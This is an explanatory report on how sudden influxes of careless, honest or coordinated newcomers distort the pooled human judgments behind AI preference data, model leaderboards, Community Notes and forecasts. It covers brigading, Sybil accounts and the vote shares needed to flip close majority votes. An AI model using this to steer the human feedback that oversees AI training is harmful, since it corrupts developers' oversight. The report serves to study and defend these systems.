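# How sudden influxes of new participants degrade the collective judgment systems used in AI oversight

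## Collective judgment in AI oversight and what counts as an influx

Many checks on artificial intelligence (AI) rely on pooled human judgment. Paid workers compare a model's answers, members of the public vote on which model is better, volunteers attach corrections to misleading posts, and forecasters estimate how fast AI will advance. Each result depends on who takes part, and the participants sometimes change within days.

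In July 2021, Prolific, a platform where researchers pay people to fill in surveys and rate things, had an influx of new participants after a TikTok video by someone unconnected with the company recommended it as a side job. Charalambides (2021), in *We recently went viral on TikTok*, counted around 30,000 signups, heavily skewed towards women in their twenties. Researchers who had set no conditions on who could answer began to complain of lopsided samples. AI researchers recruit from the same platform. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a dataset of judgments about harmful AI-generated images, the research team recruited 23 to 25 Prolific users from each of 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Quotas like these would have kept the TikTok signups from skewing the sample on those three traits.

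### The four parts of a collective judgment system

A collective judgment system is a procedure that turns many people's labels, votes, ratings or forecasts into one result. It has four parts: whom it admits, how each person judges, how it combines the judgments, and what somebody does with the result. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask nearly the same questions about AI training, and also ask how closely the judgments people express match their actual preferences.

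A system's rater pool is the people whose judgments it counts at a given time. Changing the pool alone can change the result a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports three pools' median forecasts for when an AI model will complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median was 2030 among AI experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 2037 among the general public.

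A person's judgment depends on their skill, their attention and the standard they apply. Two raters who both pick the more "helpful" answer may define "helpful" differently, and one may have read only the first line.

The aggregation rule is the formula that combines the judgments, such as a mean, a median, a majority vote or a fitted statistical model. Different rules can produce different results from the same judgments, and the rule also affects how much a newcomer changes the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three rules produce three different winners. Four voters rank the options A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. A Borda count, with two points for each first place and one for each second, gives C the win with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest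 first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. The majorities here form a cycle, so it discards the narrowest one, and B wins. If a newcomer joins who ranks B first, A second and C last, the Borda winner changes to B, the instant runoff ends in a tie, and B still wins under ranked pairs.

The harm an error does depends on how the pooled judgment is used. A badly ranked story on a discussion site wastes a few minutes of a reader's time. In AI training, a developer optimises a model against the pooled judgment, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this step can magnify errors that looked minor when the judgments were first combined.

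### Where AI oversight relies on pooled judgment

The system closest to the models is the collection of preference data, which are records of which of two AI responses a person preferred. Developers use them to train a reward model, a program that predicts these choices and whose scores guide the language model's training. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the raters have come from labor platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork and from data-labeling companies such as Scale AI. Halpern and colleagues describe standard methods as treating these raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one shared standard. An influx challenges that assumption, which implies that replacing half of the raters would change nothing.

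Arena uses public votes to rank finished models. According to its *How It Works*, anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes feed a public leaderboard. The votes also affect development, since Arena shares some of the feedback with model developers and tests models before their release. Under its earlier name, LMArena, it told voters that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release.

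Community Notes is the social network X's system for correcting misleading content, and a growing share of that content is AI-made. Volunteers write short, sourced corrections, other volunteers rate them, and X displays a note only if raters with different political perspectives agree that it helps, as the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains. This rule is a bridging algorithm, meaning that it rewards agreement among people who usually disagree. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, studied more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts about misleading images and video. Posts with AI-generated video waited a median of 11.3 hours for their first note, longer than posts with miscaptioned or edited video, but were then more likely to end in agreement among raters (about 36% against 30%). Since late 2025 AI accounts have written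 notes too, but human raters still decide which ones appear.

Public forecasts inform expectations about AI's future. Anyone can sign up for the forecasting site Metaculus and submit a probability, and the site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, according to its *FAQ*. Forecasters stake no money. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, among the site's most-cited questions.

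### Influx and slow growth

An influx is a rise in new participants fast enough to change the make-up of the rater pool before the system adjusts. *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill, 2016) describes both slow growth and an influx in NoSleep, a horror fiction community on Reddit. NoSleep took four years to gather 240,000 subscribers. In May 2014 Reddit began subscribing every new user to it automatically, and the number doubled in less than a month. Newcomers during the slow years always met a large majority of people who knew the customs, but after the change established members were soon a minority of subscribers.

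The phrase "Eternal September" comes from Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web. Each autumn, its regulars complained about an influx of inexperienced university students, which later subsided. In 1994 the internet provider America Online connected its customers to Usenet, and the influx became continuous.

The size of an influx depends on the share of judgments that newcomers contribute, which subscriber counts can overstate or understate. Many newcomers never vote, so counting all of them can exaggerate their influence. But *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) puts the share of users who vote on social platforms at about 10%, so a wave that is small relative to the whole membership may be large relative to the active voters. On Prolific, the mix of submissions shifted over the weeks after the video, as the people who had signed up began to take studies.

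An influx is defined by its speed, whether or not it does harm. By its members' account, NoSleep coped with its influx because strict moderators, an automatic rule-checker and established users who voted rule-breaking comments out of sight kept the community recognisable. One writer, however, found the tightened rules so confining that he now contributes less. This evidence is thin, because Kiene and colleagues interviewed twelve people, only one of whom had left, and they acknowledge that they may have missed those the change hurt most. Other work points the same way, though. *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore* (2022), a study of another fast-growing Reddit community, cites research in which communities kept their quality after a surge, and research in which large communities suffered less than small ones.

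### Three kinds of newcomer

Some newcomers are careless or unskilled. The psychology paper *Existing terminology related to antimicrobial resistance fails to evoke risk perceptions* reports in its methods section that many people joined Mechanical Turk when the 2020 pandemic lockdowns cost them their usual income, and that worries about inattentive workers there, already common, persisted. The study used strict screening for its Mechanical Turk sample and then added a second sample from Prolific. If careless answers are random, they mostly add noise, and collecting more answers per item helps. If careless people share a shortcut, such as always preferring the longer response, collecting more answers makes the error look more certain. The usual remedies are training and gold questions, which are items with known answers that the operator mixes in to measure each person's accuracy.

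Other newcomers, such as the young women who came to Prolific from TikTok, are honest and attentive but judge differently from the people already there. A gold question would not have caught these women, because they were doing nothing wrong. Their arrival changed the mix of participants, which could cause a rater shift, a change in how the pool judges the same items because its members have changed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which deals with changes in individual raters' condition while they work, explains why a shift is worse than noise. The effects of such changes act like extra noise if they are independent across people and over time and centre on a stable preference, but a persistent shift in one direction need not average out. The same logic applies when the pool's membership changes.

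When new participants sincerely hold different views from existing ones, the remedy is to decide whose views the result should represent, then balance or weight the pool to match. Prolific made its representative samples free for a time and pointed researchers to filters for balancing demographics. Such correction is not always needed. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly in the United States and Britain, chose the preferable action in a series of everyday scenarios. Their choices were consistent across nationality, age and gender, so an influx of young women would probably have changed the pool's demographics but not its results.

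Brigading is coordinated participation by newcomers who arrive to push one result. *Mobilizing the Trump Train* (2018) describes a case from 2016, when members of a Reddit community that supported Donald Trump organised one-star Amazon reviews of a book by the television journalist Megyn Kelly. In *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), Reddit users who discuss gun policy reported that outsiders downvote posts that fit a community's norms in order to discourage discussion. The damage can outlast the vote because downvotes also lower an author's reputation score, which affects how well that person can take part elsewhere on the site.

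Coordination does not require many people, because one person or group can control many accounts that a system counts as separate people. These are called Sybil accounts. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination. Identity checks are therefore the natural defence, but they do little against a brigade, whose members are real people with one account each. To detect brigades, an operator has to look for signs of joint action, and opinions differ on how hard that is. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* called most vote brigading easy to detect with anti-spam methods. IFTAS's *Brigading*, a guide for volunteer moderators on networks made up of many independent servers, warns that organisers can gather on one service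 and act on another, where moderators see only the arrival. Both can be right, since a single company holds the records of all its users, while a volunteer on one server lacks the records held elsewhere on the network.

A brigade and a crowd of honest critics can produce identical vote totals. IFTAS advises moderators to look for evidence of coordination and of an intent to overwhelm, because a controversial post will attract many hostile strangers who have never spoken to one another. An operator who removes every account that disagrees with the old majority will stop some brigades but also silence honest newcomers, whose disagreement may be the most useful thing they bring. Conitzer and colleagues argue that input from diverse people makes the group less likely to miss something important. Gold questions, by contrast, can let brigaders through, because a brigader can answer all of them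 correctly and still vote as instructed on the one item that matters.

### What "degrade" can mean

A collective judgment system can become less accurate, less representative of the population it is meant to represent, or easier to steer, so that the same organised effort changes the result more. Accuracy can only be measured against a known answer. Forecasts get one once the event happens or fails to happen, but many comparisons between AI responses never do. Halpern and colleagues argue that when raters disagree about values, fitting one score to their choices goes beyond estimation and decides whose preference prevails. Steerability is the hardest of the three to notice because a pool of participants can become easier to steer without any of its current results changing.

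These qualities can move in opposite directions. The pandemic arrivals made Mechanical Turk's workforce more representative, while worries about attention continued. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey provides a small example from AI. Respondents forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluation group METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Adding members of the public to the expert pool would have made it more representative of the population but moved its forecast towards a figure that a model had already exceeded.

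Protecting against steering can make a sample less representative. After the TikTok video, Prolific let researchers exclude everyone who had joined since 24 July. Such a filter also blocks any group that signs up to push a result, but it excludes honest newcomers too. Charalambides warned of another drawback, which is that long-standing participants are less naive about the studies they take.

*Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* provides the most direct evidence of a conflict between accuracy and representativeness. It compared 13,053 respondents from nine survey sources. Samples built on demographic quotas were closer to the American population, including in their attitudes, but their respondents gave less valid answers on measures such as attention, effort and honesty. This was mainly because more of them answered on mobile phones. Two simple attention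 checks at the start of the survey improved the answers substantially without making the samples less representative.

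## How averages, medians and majority votes respond when the pool changes

Simple algebra predicts how an influx changes the simplest aggregation rules. Suppose newcomers contribute a share *a* of all judgments. For a mean, or for the percentage of voters who choose an option,

new result = (1 − *a*) × old pool's result + *a* × newcomers' result.

If 60% of established raters prefer the longer of two answers and 80% of newcomers do, giving newcomers a quarter of the votes raises the overall preference for the longer answer from 60% to 65%. The change equals the newcomers' share of the votes times the difference between the two groups, so even a huge influx barely moves the result if newcomers judge much like the established raters. Statisticians model contaminated data with the same kind of mixture, and *Horospherical Depth and Busemann Median on Hadamard Manifolds* (2026), a paper on medians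 in curved spaces, does so too.

Collecting more votes reduces random error but not the shift caused by a change in the pool. With 100 votes, a result near 65% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, as large as the shift. With 10,000 votes in the same proportions, the standard error is about half a point, but the shift is still 5 points. If the newcomers are more like the population the result should represent than the old pool was, the shift reduces bias.

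*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) measured how inaccurate a large, biased sample can be. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points in May 2021. A panel of about 1,000 people that the polling company Ipsos had recruited by postal address was off by about 4 points. In April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people would have been. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024) found the same pattern in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses erred by 37% on average and one with 2,700 erred by 14%.

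These biases came from who normally answers such surveys, not from a sudden influx, but the mixture formula applies to both. Demographic weighting did not reliably fix them. The US Census Bureau weighted its large survey by education and race but still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points.

### Majority votes and the flip threshold

Under majority rule, a gradual change in the pool can leave the result untouched and then reverse it. Let *p* be the share of the old pool that answers correctly and *q* the share of newcomers that does. The vote is tied when newcomers' share reaches

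*a* = (*p* − ½) / (*p* − *q*),

and any larger share flips the result, provided that *p* is above one half and *q* below it. Coordinated opponents all choose the wrong answer, so for them *q* is zero and the threshold is 1 − 1/(2*p*).

Suppose 1,000 people have voted and 70% are right, so the correct answer leads 700 to 300. Erasing that lead takes 400 new voters who all choose the wrong answer, or about 29% of the enlarged pool. If only 52% are right, the lead is 520 to 480, and 40 such voters, about 4% of the enlarged pool, are enough to erase it.

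| Old pool answering correctly | Lead per 1,000 old voters | Share at which coordinated opponents force a tie | Share at which newcomers who are right 40% of the time force a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 40 | 4% | 17% |
| 60% | 200 | 17% | 50% |
| 70% | 400 | 29% | 67% |
| 80% | 600 | 38% | 75% |
| 90% | 800 | 44% | 80% |

Close items are therefore the easiest to overturn. A brigade with 5% of the votes can decide any item on which less than about 52.6% of the old pool is right, but no others. An operator needs to know both the size of an influx and the vote margins to tell which results are at risk.

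Close items may also be common. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labeled by 100 people for the logical relationship between the two sentences. Only 179 pairs had a label that at least 80% of people agreed on. The dataset was built to study disagreement, so margins are probably wider in routine labeling.

The table's last column describes honest newcomers who lean moderately towards the other answer. They must make up a far larger share of the pool than a brigade to reverse the result, because many of their votes cancel each other out. Careless newcomers who answer at random matter only when the margin is small. If 1,000 of them join the pool that was split 520 to 480, they have about a 10% chance of reversing the result. Their chance of reversing a 700 to 300 lead is negligible.

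Changing existing votes takes half as many people as adding new ones, because each convert takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. In the 70% example, 200 converts would tie the vote. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) analyses the equivalent problem for statistical tests by examining how many of the smallest or largest observations must be replaced with a chosen value to reverse the test's result.

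### Means and medians

Suppose a product has 200 ratings that average 4.2 out of 5, and 100 more people then rate it 1. The mean falls to (200 × 4.2 + 100 × 1)/300, or about 3.1. The median, the middle rating when all are in order, may not change. If the original ratings were 90 fives, 75 fours, 25 threes, 5 twos and 5 ones, the median is 4 before and after the new ratings.

Statisticians measure an estimate's resistance to bad data by its breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted data that can push the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005) traces the idea to Frank Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis. According to *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017), the mean of *N* honest observations has a breakdown point of 1/(*N* + 1), since adding a single bad value can move it arbitrarily far. The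 median's breakdown point is one half, the highest possible for any estimate that shifts and stretches with the data.

The mean and median respond most differently on open-ended scales. If 99 forecasters expect some advance in AI in 2032 and one enters the year 12032, the mean forecast is 2132 and the median is still 2032. On a five-star scale, adding one rating of 1 to 200 existing ratings lowers the mean by less than 0.02, so it takes many people to lower it substantially.

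Although the median has a breakdown point of one half, a smaller group can still move it a long way. Suppose the 200 ratings were 160 fives and 40 ones, which also average 4.2. The median is 5, and it stays at 5 after 119 more people rate the product 1. After 121 it is 1, although the newcomers make up only 38% of the pool. When opinion is this polarised, the median is in effect a majority vote and flips at the same point. The mean would have fallen steadily as the new ratings arrived, giving the operator more warning.

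The median is also less precise than the mean when honest ratings follow a bell curve. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) notes that the median's variance is then π/2 times the mean's. A median therefore needs about 157 ratings to match the precision of a mean of 100. If a third of the pool are sincere newcomers with a low opinion of the product, their ratings lower the mean but may have little effect on the median.

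### Correlated judgments

Newcomers often arrive together because they saw the same video, read the same forum or received the same instructions. They may then make the same mistakes. In lecture slides, the social scientist Scott Page breaks the expected squared error of an average of *n* judgments into three terms:

expected squared error = bias² + variance/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × covariance.

The mixture formula describes the bias term, which does not shrink when more people of the same kind join. The variance term, which measures how widely individual errors scatter, shrinks as *n* grows. The covariance term measures how far pairs of people err in the same direction, and it hardly changes once the crowd is large.

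If every pair of judgments has the same correlation *r*, the last two terms together equal the random error of a smaller group of independent people. The size of that group is the effective sample size,

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If the correlation *r* between voters is only 0.01, a thousand of them provide about as much information as 91 independent voters. Adding more voters can never raise that number above 1/*r*, or 100.

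Kohli applied the formula to nine AI judges from seven model families. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas the rate would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item were worth about four to six independent votes. Giving more accurate judges more weight barely helped, because reweighting votes can't add information that the judges lack.

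*SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 AI judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Pairs from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for pairs from different families. The panel still beat every individual judge, whereas in Kohli's tests the best single judge matched or beat the panel. A panel with a low effective sample size can therefore still be useful, but its raw number of votes is a poor guide to confidence.

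Adding newcomers whose errors are correlated can make a simple average less accurate. Suppose 1,000 newcomers join 100 independent raters, and the newcomers are equally skilled and unbiased, but their errors have a correlation of 0.05 with each other. The newcomers' average is only about as accurate as that of 20 independent raters, but they supply ten elevenths of the combined average. The combined pool is then about as accurate as 24 independent raters, down from 100. The loss comes from weighting everyone equally, and an operator who recognised the newcomers as a group could avoid it by giving each of them less weight.

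### When newcomers improve the result

The oldest mathematical argument for a larger crowd is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that it applies when a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Every voter must have the same probability of being right, above one half, and voters must be right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its accuracy approaches certainty. In an example from *How voting helps*, a University of Washington course slide on combining classifiers, 21 judges each err independently 30% of the time, but their majority errs only 2.6% of the time.

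Voters who never communicate may still rely on the same evidence, so a secret ballot does not make them independent in this sense. If that evidence is misleading, it misleads many of them at once. In the encyclopedia's version of the theorem that allows for this, larger groups are still more reliable, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. If most people find an AI model's false answer more convincing than a true one, a larger crowd is more likely to choose the false answer.

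The theorem also assumes equal skill, which an influx often upsets. Less accurate voters lower the average skill but give the majority more chances to outvote individual errors, and either effect can be the larger. Suppose two independent newcomers, each right with probability *q*, join an odd-sized pool of independent voters who are each right with probability *p*. The pair can change the outcome only when the old vote was decided by a single vote. They improve the majority's accuracy if

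(*q*/(1 − *q*))² > *p*/(1 − *p*).

When a pool's members are each right 70% of the time, adding two voters makes the majority vote more accurate only if each newcomer is right more than about 60% of the time. When the members are right 90% of the time, the newcomers must each be right more than 75% of the time.

A large influx of less accurate voters can improve a majority vote even when a smaller influx harms it. If 21 independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 97.4% of the time. Adding 100 independent newcomers who are right 55% of the time lowers that to about 96%, but adding 1,000 raises it above 99.9%. This gain depends heavily on independence. If the 1,000 newcomers' errors have a correlation of just 0.01, the majority is right only about 85% of the time, which is worse than the original 21 voters alone.

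For numerical estimates, the case for newcomers rests on an identity that Page calls the diversity prediction theorem:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity.

Diversity here means the average squared distance between the individual estimates and the crowd's mean. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 125. Their mean is 105, so the crowd's squared error is 25. This equals the average individual squared error, 375, minus the diversity, 350. A fourth person who guesses 80 is less accurate than the average member, with a squared error of 400, but moves the mean to 98.75 and cuts the crowd's squared error to about 1.6. If the fourth person guesses 120 instead, their squared error is also 400, but they err in the same direction as the crowd and raise its squared error to about 77.

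The identity holds for any set of numbers, and *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extended it to many other measures of error. Newcomers usually change the average individual error as well as the diversity, so an increase in diversity does not necessarily help. A brigade that submits extreme values increases diversity but generally increases average individual error by more.

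Newcomers can be less accurate than existing members and still improve a simple average. If *n* existing members have independent, unbiased errors with the same variance, adding *m* newcomers whose errors are also independent and unbiased improves the average as long as their error variance is less than (2 + *m*/*n*) times that of the existing members. A single newcomer can have about twice the variance of an existing member and still help, and newcomers who double the pool can have up to three times the variance.

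This limit is tighter when the newcomers are biased, especially for large pools. Suppose everyone's errors have a standard deviation of 10, and the newcomers also guess 3 too high on average. If four of them join a pool of four, the expected squared error of the average falls from 25 to 14.75, because the extra guesses remove much of the small pool's random error. If 100 join a pool of 100, it rises from 1 to 2.75, because the large pool had little random error to remove.

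The benefits of size also diminish quickly. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes a classroom exercise in which the decision researcher Jack Soll asks students to guess the value of the nickels that fit in a bottle. One person's guess is off by $45 on average. Averaging two guesses reduces the error to $35, and averaging three reduces it to $30. Going from 10 people to 50 improves accuracy only as much as going from one to two.

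If a few people supply most of the benefit, choosing them well may work better than admitting everyone. Mannes, Soll and Larrick tested this in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), using economists' forecasts from a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia survey. They ranked the economists by accuracy over the previous five quarters. According to the Fuqua School, the average of the ten best was more accurate than that of the whole crowd, and adding more forecasters made the average less accurate. Olsson and Loveday report in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods* (2015) that crowds of roughly 5 to 13 did best in the 2014 study, which recommended taking the top five.

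Olsson and Loveday compared small crowds of forecasters with the whole crowd, using American and euro-area forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment. Small crowds picked by accuracy over the last four quarters had a squared error 16% lower than the whole crowd's on average, and beat it in 87% of 30 tests. Picking by accuracy over all past quarters brought no average gain. Their best method started with everyone and removed one forecaster at a time, choosing whichever removal most improved the group's accuracy in the previous quarter. It cut squared error by 26% and left about ten people. Because it judged forecasters by their effect on the group, it could keep someone less accurate whose errors offset other people's.

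These results support selection when the answers become known and the same people return often enough to build a record. Newcomers have no record, so a strict selection rule excludes them all, including any who would have done better than the current members. The comparison also cannot show how selection performs during an influx, because Olsson and Loveday dropped every forecaster who had missed four or more surveys in a row.

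## Who arrives: skill, attention and background in labeling pools

Paid online pools provide some of the best measurements of how many newcomers an influx brings and how they differ from established raters, because researchers routinely ask participants in these pools about themselves and test their attention. On Mechanical Turk and Prolific, the same workforces answer surveys and label data for AI. Most of the measurements come from surveys, so they are more informative about the raters than about the labels.

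### The pandemic influx on Mechanical Turk

On 16 March 2020 the US government introduced social distancing rules, and millions of Americans were suddenly out of work. Arechar and Rand (2021), in *Turking in the time of COVID*, examined the effect on Mechanical Turk using 15,539 responses to 23 studies that their group ran between February and July. On 24 February they happened to drop their requirement that workers have at least 100 completed studies and a 95% approval rate, and began accepting anyone in the United States. This let them compare experienced workers recruited under the old rule with two groups of newcomers, those who first took part just before social distancing began and those who first took part afterwards.

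The share of brand-new accounts in each study rose from 17% to 34%. By the last few weeks, recent recruits who had faced no entry requirements made up more than 60% of participants.

The studies recorded gender, age, ethnicity and political preference, and many included the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. People who joined after the lockdown did worse on these puzzles than both other groups and were less likely to be white. Compared with the experienced workers, they were also younger, more often male and more favourable to the Republican Party. This brought them closer to the national average, and the platform's usual surplus of Democrats almost disappeared.

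They were also less attentive than the experienced workers:

| Measure | Experienced workers | Joined just before lockdown | Joined after lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave at least one puzzle answer that was neither correct nor the tempting one | 15% | 29% | 38% |
| Gave the same personal details in a follow-up survey | 97% | 91% | 88% |
| Completed "dog is to puppy as cat is to ___" correctly | 100% | 92% | 87% |
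| Connected through a suspicious internet provider | 3% | 14% | 10% |

Few newcomers answered at random. They rarely gave more than one odd puzzle answer, and they took longer over the studies than experienced workers did. Arechar and Rand checked this because random clicking can make a sample look diverse, for example by producing an implausible number of non-white Republicans. The demographic differences between newcomers and experienced workers remained after suspicious accounts were removed. In a small sample of people whose details matched in the follow-up, the two groups still differed in age and politics, but no longer clearly in gender or ethnicity.

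Newcomers accounted for most of the change in the pool. Some of it came from the experienced workers who kept taking part, because they were younger, less reflective and less often white than those who had taken part before the lockdown.

The lockdown seems to have lowered the pool's attentiveness mainly by bringing in more newcomers, since those who had joined just before it were already much less attentive than experienced workers. On one attention check, 23% of all newcomers failed, compared with 3% of experienced workers. By the mixture formula, a sample that is 60% newcomers would fail about 15% of the time. Practice on the group's studies explained little of the gap, because experienced workers did better than newcomers who had taken just as many of them. However, Arechar and Rand could not count studies taken for other researchers, so wider experience of such checks may still have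 helped.

### Why other samples looked stable

Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2020) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Demographic Stability on Mechanical Turk Despite COVID-19*. They used records from CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers recruit and screen Mechanical Turk workers. The records covered nearly everyone available on the platform, and the researchers found no demographic change due to the pandemic. A laboratory that studied paranoia throughout 2020 reports in CloudResearch's *Pandemic, Paranoia, and the Participant Pool* that the demographic and geographic make-up of its samples also stayed the same.

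Both findings can be right, because many researchers screen out newcomers. The paranoia laboratory required participants to have completed more than 100 studies and to have an approval rate above 90%, which excluded new accounts, and it suggested that such filters had protected its data. Similarly, Arechar and Rand note that social scientists who recruit through CloudResearch usually apply the restrictions that defined the experienced group in Moss and colleagues' records, and that group changed much less. Social science participants were also a minority in those records. An influx can therefore change one sample greatly and another very little, even when both are drawn from the same platform in the same month.

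This protection is partly temporary. Arechar and Rand expected many of the new accounts to meet the usual requirements within a few weeks, and a filter based on completed tasks would then let them through.

Stable demographics do not guarantee stable judgments either. Aksoy, Chadd and colleagues found in *Behavioral Changes of MTurkers during the COVID-19 Pandemic* that workers during the pandemic made different economic choices from earlier workers in many contexts, even after accounting for changes in demographics. The pandemic may have changed how the same people behaved, so new workers may not account for all of the difference. Either way, matching a new sample to an old one on age and gender would not have restored the old answers.

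### Honest newcomers on Prolific

The TikTok signups of 2021 changed the mix of ages and genders in Prolific's samples, but nobody showed that the newcomers were careless. When Charalambides apologised to researchers for the quality of their data, the evidence was this demographic change, with no comparison of attention or accuracy.

The influx revealed that Prolific had never balanced samples by default, although its customers assumed it did. Prolific credited platform fees to researchers whose studies had drawn fewer than 25% men since the video. It also suggested admitting only people with at least 20 past submissions, which would roughly restore the mid-July pool. It began planning a tool to balance demographics within a single study.

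Balancing a sample during recruitment is better than correcting it afterwards. Suppose 25 of 100 raters are men and the target is half. Each man's answer must count three times as much as each woman's, and the weighted sample is only as precise as 75 equally weighted answers. With 10 men, it is only as precise as 36 equally weighted answers. Weighting by gender also assumes that the women in the sample judge as women in general do, which is doubtful when so many of them are in their twenties and arrived through the same video.

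### The 2018 fall in quality on Mechanical Turk

In August 2018 Max Hui Bai, a graduate student at the University of Minnesota, asked a Facebook group for psychology researchers whether anyone else had noticed worse data from Mechanical Turk. Many had. Participants were contradicting themselves and writing nonsense, and well-established experiments were giving strange results. Chmielewski and Kucker (2020) measured the decline with data collected before, during and after that summer. More participants failed validity checks, a widely used personality questionnaire became less reliable, and well-established findings failed to replicate. Screening out people who failed the checks reduced these problems.

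Some researchers blamed bots (programs that fill in surveys automatically). The Monkey Cage's *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research* (2018), by the political scientist Ryan Kennedy and colleagues, blamed people abroad who used remote servers to appear to be in the United States. The team audited 30 studies meant for Americans, which had drawn 21,418 respondents since 2013. Foreign and disguised connections had risen sharply since February 2018 and reached almost 25% in one study that September.

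Some Americans use such servers for privacy, so Kennedy's team ran two more surveys, with 2,010 respondents, to see whether disguised connections produced worse data. Respondents with disguised connections failed more attention and quality checks than any other group, including people whose connections were openly foreign. The evidence that Venezuela's economic collapse drove the rise is weaker. Venezuela accounted for almost 18% of the foreign connections the team could locate and India for about 12%, but the people who successfully hid their location may have come from elsewhere.

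In *After the Bot Scare*, Moss and Litman also traced the problem to foreign workers, and they collected high-quality data once they blocked connections from the servers. But in 2022 the psychologists Webb and Tangney judged that fewer than 3% of the responses to their Mechanical Turk questionnaire came from people. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Justin Sulik objected that they had used raw data, counted unfinished questionnaires and assumed that failed attention checks meant bots. People often fail such checks too, especially in long, boring surveys.

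*The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All* (Jaffe, Moss and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that the bad data came from people rather than bots. The researchers showed Mechanical Turk workers with poor records pictures of things that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, which Indians call a brinjal. The workers gave the Indian name 96% of the time. They also showed human biases, such as guessing a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number, and the researchers interviewed some of them by video. CloudResearch, which Litman co-founded, sells screening against bad respondents, but it could sell that screening whether the respondents were people or bots.

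These workers exchanged tips on getting into surveys, but they were not a brigade, because they wanted payment and had no particular result to push. Their errors still leaned toward yes, perhaps because they hoped to qualify for more studies. This bias distorts results most when the thing being measured is rare. Suppose one image in 100 is harmful, one person labels each image, and 4% of raters flag everything. Even if all the other raters are perfect, about four in five flags will fall on harmless images.

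### When attention checks stop repairing the data

By 2024, screening no longer repaired Mechanical Turk data as well as it had in 2018. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, gave people 27 pairs of opposite statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one statement should disagree with its opposite, so answers to each pair should be negatively correlated. They were negatively correlated for 23 pairs among 100 people on Prolific, and for 21 pairs among 100 people on Connect, a newer CloudResearch platform. Among 400 people on Mechanical Turk, answers to 26 of the 27 pairs were positively correlated. The correlation between the two statements about talking was −0.48 on Prolific, −0.56 on Connect and +0.46 on Mechanical Turk.

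Purely random answers would have pulled the correlations towards zero without reversing them. Kay attributes the reversal to careless people, who often choose the same option many times in a row, or alternate between "agree" and "strongly agree", and so give similar answers to opposite statements.

Kay then removed everyone who answered faster than two seconds per item, gave the same response to over half of the items in a row, or failed at least two of four items that told them which option to choose. This cut 47% of the sample, but 18 of the 27 pairs remained positively correlated.

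Requiring a good record did not solve the problem either. Kay recruited 600 more Mechanical Turk workers who had each completed over 500 tasks with an approval rate above 95%, and again 26 pairs were positively correlated. The checks removed 61% of this group, a larger share than in the unfiltered sample. Among the workers who remained, seven pairs were still positively correlated, and only one, about being a Democrat or a Republican, became clearly negative. Kay suspects that many of these workers regularly answer carelessly without having their work rejected, which would make the approval rate a poor guide to quality.

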